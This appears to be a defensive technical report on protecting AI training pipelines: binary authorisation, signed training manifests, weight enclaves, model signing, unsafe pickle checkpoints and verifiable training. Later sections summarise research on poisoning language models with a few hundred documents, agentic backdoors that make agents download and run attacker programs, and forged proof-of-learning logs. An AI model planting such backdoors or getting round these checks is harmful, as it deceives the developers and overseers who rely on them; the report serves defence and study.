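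North Pole Security now sells a similar system, in which a program with enough votes becomes available to a group of users or to the customer's whole company. Users can't vote for known malware. North Pole says in its marketing that voting kept more than 100,000 Google Macs in lockdown for over a decade "without blocking legitimate work", but it doesn't say how often staff approved something harmful. A vote shows only that an employee wants to use a program, so new malware that the scanners don't recognise could still get through.

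### The problem with interpreters

A Python program is a text file, called a script, that the Python interpreter reads and carries out. When an engineer types `python train.py`, the operating system starts the interpreter, and the allowlisting agent checks only the interpreter's digest or signature. These are the same whether the script trains a model or copies it to another country, so a company that allows Python allows any script that Python can read. Python can also run commands typed in directly, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes, so an attacker may not even need to save a file.

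Santa ignores scripts by design, and AI developers can't easily avoid this gap because so much machine-learning code is in Python. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* explains that controlling scripts wasn't worth the administrative work and might stop some applications that use temporary scripts from working. Santa also doesn't check the libraries that an approved program loads while running, so malicious code could enter that way.

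Administrators can narrow the gap with rules that check a program's arguments, for example by letting Python start only with a particular script. But such a rule checks only the script's name, so anyone who can edit the file can still run any code they like.

Binary authorisation for containers handles scripts better. An image's digest covers every file in the image, including Python and any scripts packed with it, so changing one line of a script changes the digest. The digest doesn't cover scripts that the job downloads after it starts, or commands that someone passes to Python as arguments. Google's rule on configuration addresses those commands. Without it, an engineer could use an approved image that contains Python to run a short program written entirely on the command line.

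### Overrides and exceptions

Sometimes a company urgently needs to run code that fails the policy. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to divert traffic from failing servers and can't wait for the change to go through the normal process. The checking system could also break down and prevent other jobs from starting. Google therefore has an emergency flag that bypasses the check.

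An attacker who has taken over an engineer's account could use the same flag. The policy may not stop this, so Google relies on people noticing. Anyone who uses the flag has to give a reason. BAB logs the job, with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's product for Kubernetes has a similar override, and its use appears in the audit logs. Google Cloud says the product's continuous checks also log Pods deployed this way.

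Overrides have to be rare. Spradlin and colleagues warn that if there are too many, investigators may not be able to tell an attack from normal use. A company with a slow normal process will probably see more overrides, because its engineers will have more reason to bypass it.

An alert sent after an override may come too late to protect model weights, because a thief could copy them before the security team reads it, and the developer couldn't get them back. Google's description of the override doesn't mention approval by a second person. An AI developer could require that approval for any job that can read the weights, much as the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people for operations on weights. Emergency repairs would take longer, but many may not need an override, because returning to the last approved version would usually satisfy the policy.

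Binary authorisation can also have longer-lasting exceptions. At Google, services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or turn BAB off, and in rare cases other services can do the same with an approved exception. Some services opt out of blocking and have only the later checks, and Google uses alternative controls for some machine-learning code. Block's example policy skips images that have an exception or come from an approved repository. Each exception may be reasonable when granted but can outlast its reason, so it helps to give every exception an owner and an expiry date.

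Outsiders can't tell how much these gaps matter in practice. Google's *Software Supply Chain Integrity*, a submission to NIST, describes BAB as mandatory for all of Google's production workloads, and Dark Reading's *Google Launches SLSA, a New Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) repeats the claim. Google's more detailed account says that every service on Borg must have a policy, but that some policies require very little. These accounts are compatible, but readers can't tell from the word "mandatory" how many jobs have to meet the three default rules.

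Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from the companies that built them, and Google and North Pole Security also sell related products. Google, Block and Shopify give no figures on how many jobs their full rules cover, how many have exceptions, how often staff use overrides, or how many deployments the checks block. Google launches 4 billion containers a week, but that figure does not measure how strict the containers' policies are.

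The companies probably have much of this information. Google shares data internally on how well its systems comply, and Block has an alert for unusually high refusal rates. Block also tests its controller with images that are unsigned, signed with the wrong key or from the wrong build system, and repeats these tests whenever an engineer proposes a change. The number of blocked deployments would be hard to interpret by itself, since many could be honest mistakes like request B. Two more useful figures would be the share of jobs able to read sensitive data that have to meet all the default rules, and the number of times a year someone overrides those rules.

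## Applying authorisation to training runs, data and checkpoints

Binary authorisation at Google normally relies on a second engineer having read the code before it runs. Google says this doesn't suit "iterative development of machine learning code" or high-frequency data analysis, so it uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review" for both. It doesn't describe those controls or say whether they apply to the training runs of its largest models.

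### Why training code is hard to review

Google gives no reasons for the exception, but some are fairly obvious. A researcher testing an idea may change a training script every hour and discard most versions the same day. If each version had to wait two hours for a colleague's approval, the researcher could try only about four a day. The colleague would spend much of the day reading code that nobody will use again, and would probably start approving it without reading it.

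The code also only partly determines the result. A reviewer can see that someone has doubled the learning rate, but can't tell from the code how this will affect the model. They can also confirm that the script reads the approved dataset, but can't read the dataset itself.

A reviewer can learn a good deal about what an ordinary program will do by reading its source code. Training code, however, produces what Google (2025) calls an "uninspectable collection of weights (sometimes also with arbitrary code)". A reviewer who reads training code can catch a line that copies the weights to an outside server, but learns little about how the model will answer a question.

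These problems are smaller for the final run of a large model. Engineers change its code less often, since a mistake could waste weeks of computing time, and a day of review is short compared with the run. A developer can therefore exempt small experiments from review and still review its most important runs.

### A manifest for one run

This scheme combines ideas from four sources. The check before a job starts comes from Google, and the rule that a job can't access the key that signs its records comes from SLSA. The industry paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) covers when to sign and verify a model. The separate treatment of sensitive weights comes from the Security Level 5 draft. None of these sources describes the whole scheme or reports a test of it.

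Suppose the developer of base-60k has found the altered forum file and wants to restart training from base-40k. The new job, number 4620, needs a training manifest, which lists the digests of everything that goes into the run. The values are again invented:

| Input | Entry | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Image `e05b77…`, built from commit `c4d8f1…` | The build platform, after a review by two engineers |
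| Configuration | `2b6d90…`, which sets the learning rate, data order, random seed and a checkpoint every 5,000 steps | The pre-training team |
| Data | Manifest `c81f3e…`, listing 2,139 files without the altered one | The data team |
| Starting checkpoint | base-40k, digest `71ab0e…` | The training platform, which signed it when job 4471 saved it |

Two people then sign the whole training manifest to show that they approved this particular combination of inputs. Separate signatures on the four inputs would not be enough, because an attacker could combine inputs that were approved for different purposes. For example, an attacker could pair the old data manifest, which includes the forum file, with an experimental configuration that turns off a data filter, because both still have valid signatures.

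### The check before the job gets its keys

The developer stores the data and checkpoints in encrypted form, and a separate key service holds the keys. When someone submits job 4620, the service:

1. verifies both signatures on the training manifest;
2. compares the image and configuration that the job would use with the digests in the manifest, and checks the image's provenance;
3. makes sure that nobody has withdrawn any of the inputs since the manifest was signed off;
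4. releases the keys for the listed data and for base-40k.

If the job fails a check, it gets no keys, much as a job at Google that fails a check gets no certificate. The keys open only the inputs to one run, whereas Google's certificate identifies a service that may have access to many files. A thief who took over job 4620 therefore could not use its keys to read another team's model.

Checking every data file before a training run starts could take hours. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and a single process that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need more than eight hours to check it. An attacker could also change a file after the check. It is better for the data loader to check each file's digest as it reads the file and stop the run if the digest doesn't match, as the loader for job 4471 could have done.

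Machines fail during long training runs, and the job has to restart from its latest checkpoint, sometimes in the middle of the night. The policy can allow the restart without new signatures if the manifest hasn't changed and the same job saved the checkpoint. But engineers need a new manifest if they lower the learning rate or skip a batch of data that makes training unstable. With two such changes a week, a three-month run would have about 26 manifests, which seems manageable.

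Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into this scheme because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can list the digests of that data in advance. The manifest can list the tasks, the programs that grade the answers and the starting model, and the platform can log the digests of the generated text later. People would then have approved only the process that produces the data.

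### From checkpoint to release

When job 4620 saves a checkpoint, the training platform computes the checkpoint's digest and signs a statement linking that digest to the job's manifest. The manifest identifies the checkpoint the job started from, which has its own signed statement linking it to an earlier manifest, and so on back to the first random weights. As in an SLSA build, the training code must not have access to the signing key.

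The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible. If the developer signs only at publication, an insider could replace the weights after training ends, and the signature would cover the replacement. A second signature at publication is useful as proof that someone approved the release. Neither signature proves that the job carried out the training its manifest describes, which is much harder to establish.

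The last check comes before the service that answers users' questions gets the key to the final weights. Besides the signature and the chain of manifests, it can cover the results of safety tests. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, such as a benchmark score. An evaluation team could sign a claim about a model's properties that includes the digest of the model it tested. If someone swapped the model afterwards, the new digest would not match the one in the claim, and the service would not get the key.

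A quantised copy also has a new digest, so it would fail this check even if the developer made it honestly. The developer can test the copy as well, or accept a signed record of how it made the copy from the tested model. Testing the copy takes more work but is safer, because quantisation can change a model's behaviour.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model just before loading it into memory, even if it was already verified when downloaded. The file may have been on disk for months since then.

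### Separating experiments from sensitive weights

Google allows development and testing jobs to run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data. This exception avoids the problem a developer would face if it applied all these checks to every experiment. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar distinction to model weights.

Under the draft, the developer keeps its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of its internal network that must each fit within one facility. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need this protection. Any work that reads these models' weights directly takes place in an enclave, including training, answering requests, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

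| | Inside a weight enclave | Elsewhere on the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Training and running the most sensitive models | Research experiments and work on less sensitive models |
| Code | Only tested and signed code | Unreviewed experiments may run in confined machines with few privileges |
| Interactive coding | Prohibited | Not subject to the enclave's ban |
| Outgoing data | Hardware limits the rate | No connection to outside networks |

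The ban on interactive coding closes the gap that interpreters leave in binary allowlisting. Engineers must submit code as a finished, signed program instead of typing commands into a Python session with access to the weights.

One of the draft's strictest rules is its version of SI-7(15), a NIST control that requires an organisation to verify signatures on chosen software before installing it. The draft requires the accelerators in an enclave to verify the signatures on all code they run, including "operators", the small programs that carry out single calculations such as multiplying two matrices. In an ordinary server, the main processor sends operators to the accelerator, so an intruder who controlled that processor could send one that copies the weights. Under the draft's rule, the accelerator would not run it without a valid signature.

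An intruder might still combine approved operators in a harmful way. Copying a block of numbers and writing out a result are both normal parts of running a model, but in the wrong order they could output the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences: the accelerator's firmware could accept operators only in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge many operators into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or together. The draft leaves open whether these methods are feasible and says that current accelerators fall short of its requirements. Developers therefore can't yet fully follow this part of SI-7(15), which mainly serves as a specification for future hardware.

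### Would this slow research down?

The draft requires signatures only for code that runs beside the sensitive weights, so that researchers can still try other things quickly. A laboratory that made every experiment wait for tests and signatures could fall behind one that didn't. If a researcher ran 30 small experiments and one job on the flagship model each week, and each approval took two hours, approving only the flagship job would cause two hours of delay, compared with 62 hours for approving every job.

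This works less well for people who study the flagship model itself. Interpretability researchers often choose each measurement based on the last, and under the ban on interactive coding each step would need its own signed program. They could develop their methods on a smaller model outside the enclave, but some of the behaviour they want to study may appear only in the large one. The rules would therefore slow some safety research more than most other work.

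The limit on outgoing data could cause delays too. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. Anyone checking that reasoning for signs of deception would have to do so inside the enclave.

Unreviewed experiments can also affect a model without reading its weights. Suppose a researcher writes an experimental filter that removes low-quality text, and the pre-training team uses the resulting dataset for the flagship model. If the filter contained malicious code, it could have added poisoned documents. The key service should therefore refuse any input that came from an unreviewed job. To use the dataset, the team could either rerun the filter after someone reviews it or screen the dataset as strictly as data from outside the company.

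### Signing a model as one bundle

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer. If a developer signs them separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) specification for signing the files together.

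The signing program computes a digest of each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signed manifest in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. To verify the model, a user's software checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with those in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a user who needs only some of the files can verify just those. This helps when a site offers the same weights in several formats.

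The specification works with a company's existing certificates, an ordinary key pair, or Sigstore's short-lived certificates. A training platform could use any of these to sign its own checkpoints.

In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described custom signature fields and details such as training data sources as future additions. The specification could then show who signed a model and whether anyone had changed it since, but developers needed another format to record how they had trained it.

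Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work, with contributions from Meta, Microsoft and others. It is less clear how many people use it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, have integrated the specification, but also describes the work with Kaggle as an experiment and a prototype. HiddenLayer describes both sites as "actively adopting" it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, but the listing for a later release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labelled it alpha software in October 2025. OpenSSF doesn't report how many models have signatures or how many users check them.

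In the Kaggle prototype, the site signs a model automatically when its author uploads it, using the author's identity on the site. This is convenient, but it doesn't protect the model between training and upload. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing prevents a malicious or compromised site from altering models, which is true if the author signs the model before uploading it. But if the site both confirms the author's identity and makes the signature, an intruder who controls the site could alter a model and sign it again in the author's name. The author might find the false signature in Sigstore's public log, but only by looking for it.

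### How long signing takes

Almost all the time it takes to sign a model is spent hashing it. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. One process that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If 64 such processes share the work equally, they need about 16 seconds, provided the storage system can supply 128 gigabytes a second.

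SHA-256 has to process a file from start to finish, because each step uses the result of the one before. The signing program therefore splits large files into pieces, hashes the pieces in parallel and signs the list of their digests. The verifier has to split the files in the same way, or the digests won't match.

Sigstore published measurements for an early version of its tool. The largest model in the test was Falcon-7B, which takes up 14 gigabytes. The last column scales the results up to 2 terabytes:

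| Machine | Method | Time to sign 14 GB | Equivalent for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | Without splitting files into pieces | 12.2 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2.1 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | Either | About 2 minutes | Nearly 5 hours |

Sigstore ran each test only once, so the figures are rough. They also include a fixed overhead of about a second, even for an 8-kilobyte model. However, the larger machine could have held all of Falcon-7B in memory, whereas a 2-terabyte model would have to come from slower storage. The newer tool may perform differently.

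A checkpoint for resuming training is larger. One common training method keeps 14 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser state, so the trillion-parameter model would need 14 terabytes per checkpoint. The 64 processes could hash that in a little under two minutes. With hourly checkpoints, hashing would take about 3 per cent of the time between them, and training could continue meanwhile. Hashing time is therefore not a good reason for a well-equipped developer to leave its checkpoints unsigned.

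### Model files that run code when loaded

Binary authorisation checks a program and its settings, but usually not the files the program opens later. This matters because some model files can contain code. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which PyTorch has long used for checkpoints.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Some instructions import and call Python functions. In an ordinary checkpoint, these calls create arrays and fill them with the weights. An attacker can write a file that calls a different function, such as one that runs a command on the computer. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

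A malicious pickle file can run a command with the same access as the program that loads it. If a training job loads the file, the command can read the job's keys and weights, even if the job's image and configuration are exactly the ones that people approved. A signature on the file wouldn't help if the attacker published and signed it.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because it has no instruction for calling a function. A file contains only a short header, which gives the name, shape, number type and position of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. A developer can make such a format compulsory. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a company might apply even to models with valid signatures.

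Switching from pickle to safetensors still leaves some risks. A model with an unusual design may come with its own Python files, and some loading tools will run these if the user agrees. The program that reads safetensors files could have a bug. The switch also doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers in either format. Converting an old pickle file requires loading it once, which is safest on an isolated machine with no keys, from which the developer keeps only the converted file.

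Some teams scan pickle files instead. A scanner reads the instructions without carrying them out and looks for functions that attackers are known to use. But a list of forbidden functions is hard to complete, because Python has so many functions and some that look harmless can run commands indirectly. Scanners can also miss commands in damaged files. Python carries out the instructions in order, so a command near the start will run even if the rest of the file is unreadable. A scanner that stops with an error at the damaged part may not report that command.

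Allowing only the few functions that a checkpoint needs is safer than scanning for malicious ones, much as allowlisting programs is safer than relying on antivirus software. PyTorch has restricted checkpoint loading in this way by default since version 2.6. A flaw in the loader could still let an attacker through.

### Signed data can still be poisoned

The data for job 4620 could be harmful even if its signature is valid, because the approved files may include text that an attacker put on a public website before the developer collected it.

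*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) is the largest test so far of how much text such an attacker would need. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones had much more training data. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

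Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, were enough for an attack to succeed at every model size they tested. This was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

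The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a clear sign of gibberish, and the models whose training data included 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with increases of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

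The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, fine-tuning data would be harder for an attacker to reach than web text, since developers usually choose it more carefully.

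These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and does limited harm. A trillion-parameter model would be about 77 times the size of the largest one in the study. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

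*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor could survive later training. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the agent with 4 billion parameters did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for the one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

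So clean training at the end didn't reliably remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. But 0.1 per cent of the data in this experiment was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the attack worked for only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. With that trigger, the larger number of documents had worked for about 10 per cent.

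An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching a finished dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting, according to the paper. Placing 500,000 documents would require posting on about 385 million pages.

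Filters can make the attack harder, but an attacker can respond by planting more documents. If 2,500 reach the filter and it removes 90 per cent, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to remove more than 96 per cent of 2,500 documents, or more than 99.6 per cent of 25,000. Hu and colleagues add that their poisoned documents could look like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

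Signed data manifests still help a developer trace an attack afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that developers record which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that they can rescan old data when the software improves. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model later. A developer that kept only the digests and deleted the text would lose this advantage.

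Because nobody can guarantee that training data is clean, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions as well as its training data. A developer could run the agent in an isolated environment with few privileges, or require a person to approve risky commands. In their experiment, a rule against running downloaded programs without approval would have blocked the attack, whichever trigger set it off.

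## Experiments on checking that a training run was carried out as declared

The signed statement linking job 4620's final weights to its training manifest doesn't prove that the job carried out the training as declared. An outsider can't check this by repeating the run and comparing digests, as they could for a reproducible build, because even an honest repeat gives different weights.

Researchers first tried to work around this problem by accepting near matches. More recently, they have either made the arithmetic exactly reproducible or replaced the rerun with a cryptographic proof or a signed report from a chip.

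### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1 in turn
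- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on which thread finishes first. The order can also change with the number of GPUs and the type of chip. A different order changes the result only slightly, but the next training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the difference grows as training continues.

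*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two training runs of a 150-million-parameter model with the same code, settings and seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. On the paper's measure, the two sets of weights were 1.12 apart, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds, so using the same seed removed only about a fifth of the difference.

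### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a run in short pieces, before the differences have time to grow. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings, the data used in each step and digests of that data. A verifier then:

1. tests whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers, or asks for a log of how they were made;
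2. measures how far the weights moved between each saved checkpoint and the next;
3. picks the largest movements in each pass through the data and re-runs those stretches of training;
4. accepts each stretch if the new weights are within a set distance, the tolerance, of the logged ones.

The verifier concentrates on large changes to the weights because honest training mostly changes them in small steps. A forger who skipped some of the training would probably have to make larger changes.

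The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding differences in an honest run but narrow enough to reject an unrelated model. Jia and colleagues measured the error from re-running training on small image classifiers, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For one of the classifiers, ResNet-20, re-running a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but re-running all 200 passes through the data gave 0.955. One checkpoint per pass was enough to keep the error well below 1. Many developers already save that many, so the scheme needed little extra storage.

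Jia and colleagues wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to catch faulty machines in shared training projects. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

### Forged logs and undeclared data

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later undermined that argument by showing that forged logs can pass the check. It concluded that designing a provably robust version requires a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

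The tolerance gives a forger some freedom, because the re-run steps only have to end near the logged weights. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), a successful forgery could give one model two acceptable logs, only one of which lists a particular document as training data. An engineer who used the forged log to trace the altered forum file could clear a model that had trained on it.

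*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested the data more directly. In its scheme, the developer commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards. The verifier also uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. If the log lists a document in one stretch of training, the model should show this effect at the end of that stretch. Choi and colleagues reported that their methods caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

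This method gives better evidence that a model was trained on the declared data than that it was trained on nothing else. A model could show the expected effect for every declared document and still have been trained on 250 undeclared ones. Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the method couldn't reliably detect added data when they compared it with their own in *Training Witnesses*.

### Making the arithmetic repeat exactly

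If honest runs match exactly, a verifier doesn't need a tolerance and can compare digests. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU by calculating with extra digits and then rounding them off. If one GPU gets 0.123412 and another gets 0.123414, both round to 0.1234. But 0.123449 and 0.123451 round in different directions, so the trainer logs which way it rounded borderline cases and the auditor rounds them the same way. The largest language model in the experiment was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

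In September 2026, the company Gensyn applied exact repetition to a complete pretraining run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software performs every sum in a fixed order on all the hardware it supports, including NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips. It also standardises details such as whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so a single machine can replay the whole cluster's work one piece at a time.

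Gensyn published the data, a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step and compare the result with its digest. The run had roughly 85,000 steps. At the speeds in the paper, one H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay each step, or more than two years to replay them all. The plan is therefore for many volunteers to check a few steps each.

Making training exactly repeatable made it much slower. On Gensyn's cluster of 48 GPUs, ordinary PyTorch software processed 1.14 million tokens a second and the repeatable version 217,000, about a fifth as many. Computing the digests reduced this to 169,000. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the slowdown from the digests by computing them on the GPUs. Partly because of the overall slowdown, they trained their model on about a tenth as many tokens as the similar open model OLMo 2 1B, and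 it does worse on benchmarks.

If an auditor and a trainer both use Gensyn's library, any hidden fault in it would affect both of them, much as a compromised compiler can affect two builders who both use it. Gensyn describes the library as proprietary, which could make it harder to check independently.

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduced the overhead by avoiding rounding. In the three-number example, order mattered because one of the partial sums needed a 25th binary digit. CertiSum works with 4-bit numbers, whose products are so short that their sums usually fit within 24 digits. In a test on web text, 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results fit. CertiSum keeps the hardware's fast answer when it can confirm that no rounding occurred, and otherwise calculates the exact sum by a slower method.

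In a 200-step experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights. Splitting the work differently among the AMD chips did not change the weights. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, steps with large inputs took 12 to 61 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, and steps with small inputs took up to 77 per cent longer. This overhead is far lower than Gensyn's, but 200 steps is a short test.

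Much of this overhead comes from letting the auditor use different machines. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of only 2 per cent for a deterministic version of NVIDIA's training software, Megatron Core, which can repeat a run exactly but only on the same hardware in the same arrangement. A developer checking its own runs could accept that restriction more easily than an outside auditor could.

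### Re-running a random sample

Repeating a whole training run takes as much compute as the original, so an auditor may want to check only some of the steps. The developer first has to seal its records, for example by publishing a digest of them. The steps should be chosen at random only after that, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could cheat on the others.

If the auditor checks each step with probability p, and the developer altered k steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

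- P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1 per cent, the auditor has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of 250 altered steps, but only about a 10 per cent chance if ten steps are altered. An attacker who could fit 250 poisoned documents into ten steps would usually escape detection, though the backdoor might not work as well as one spread over the run. Checking the steps after the tampering doesn't help, because they follow correctly from the altered weights.

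Liu and Sharma tested such a system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every step, software on the trainer's machine adds a signed record to a chain. Each record contains digests of the data and optimiser state and a compact fingerprint of the weights. The software also replays a random 1 per cent of the steps during training. The verifier later reads the chain instead of repeating the run. On two GPUs, the system increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent.

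The system caught nearly all data tampering on the scale of known poisoning attacks. But Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to find by random sampling. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate a disguised program on their own machine. That assumption might be good enough for an academic leaderboard, one of the system's intended uses, but it is weaker for a frontier model, where a state attacker could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

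In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The provider seals a record of each step, and the auditor replays a sample of the steps, each from the nearest earlier checkpoint. If one step in a run of 200 has been altered, checking ten at random has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by checking more of the steps where the model's error or weights changed by an unusual amount.

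Targeting suspicious steps worked for some kinds of cheating. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the suspicious group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, targeting cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened it by 38 per cent in a test with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do. A dishonest provider could also report smooth, ordinary-looking values to keep altered steps out of the suspicious group.

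The replay was exact for 2,100 steps across models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but these runs trained only small adapters and left the original weights unchanged. The auditor also has to see the model and the data, which some developers won't allow.

### Proof without re-running

A trusted execution environment can produce evidence about a training run without replaying it. The processor isolates the training program and signs a report of what it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs each provide such a report and encrypt the data passing between them. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses such hardware to attest to properties of large models. The auditor has to trust the chip makers, and someone still has to review the training program.

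Older GPUs lack these features. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) aims to prove that training followed a privacy rule. It keeps the weights and optimiser in a protected part of an ordinary processor. An unprotected GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and the processor recomputes a random part of that arithmetic.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private inputs, and it relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. This would suit a developer that wants to keep its weights and data secret, although *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the verifier still learns the training method. For a frontier developer, that method may also be a valuable secret.

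*zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes less than a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

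Fine-tuning is easier to check because only a small adapter changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents proofs that fail if the trainer uses data from outside the approved set, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a trainer can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the run.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training steps by proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify, based on tests of separate components of the model.

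The proof is similar to a signed benchmark result that the developer can't fake. It doesn't show which data or code produced the weights, although the paper's title includes the words "Proof of Training". A backdoored model could pass if the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger.

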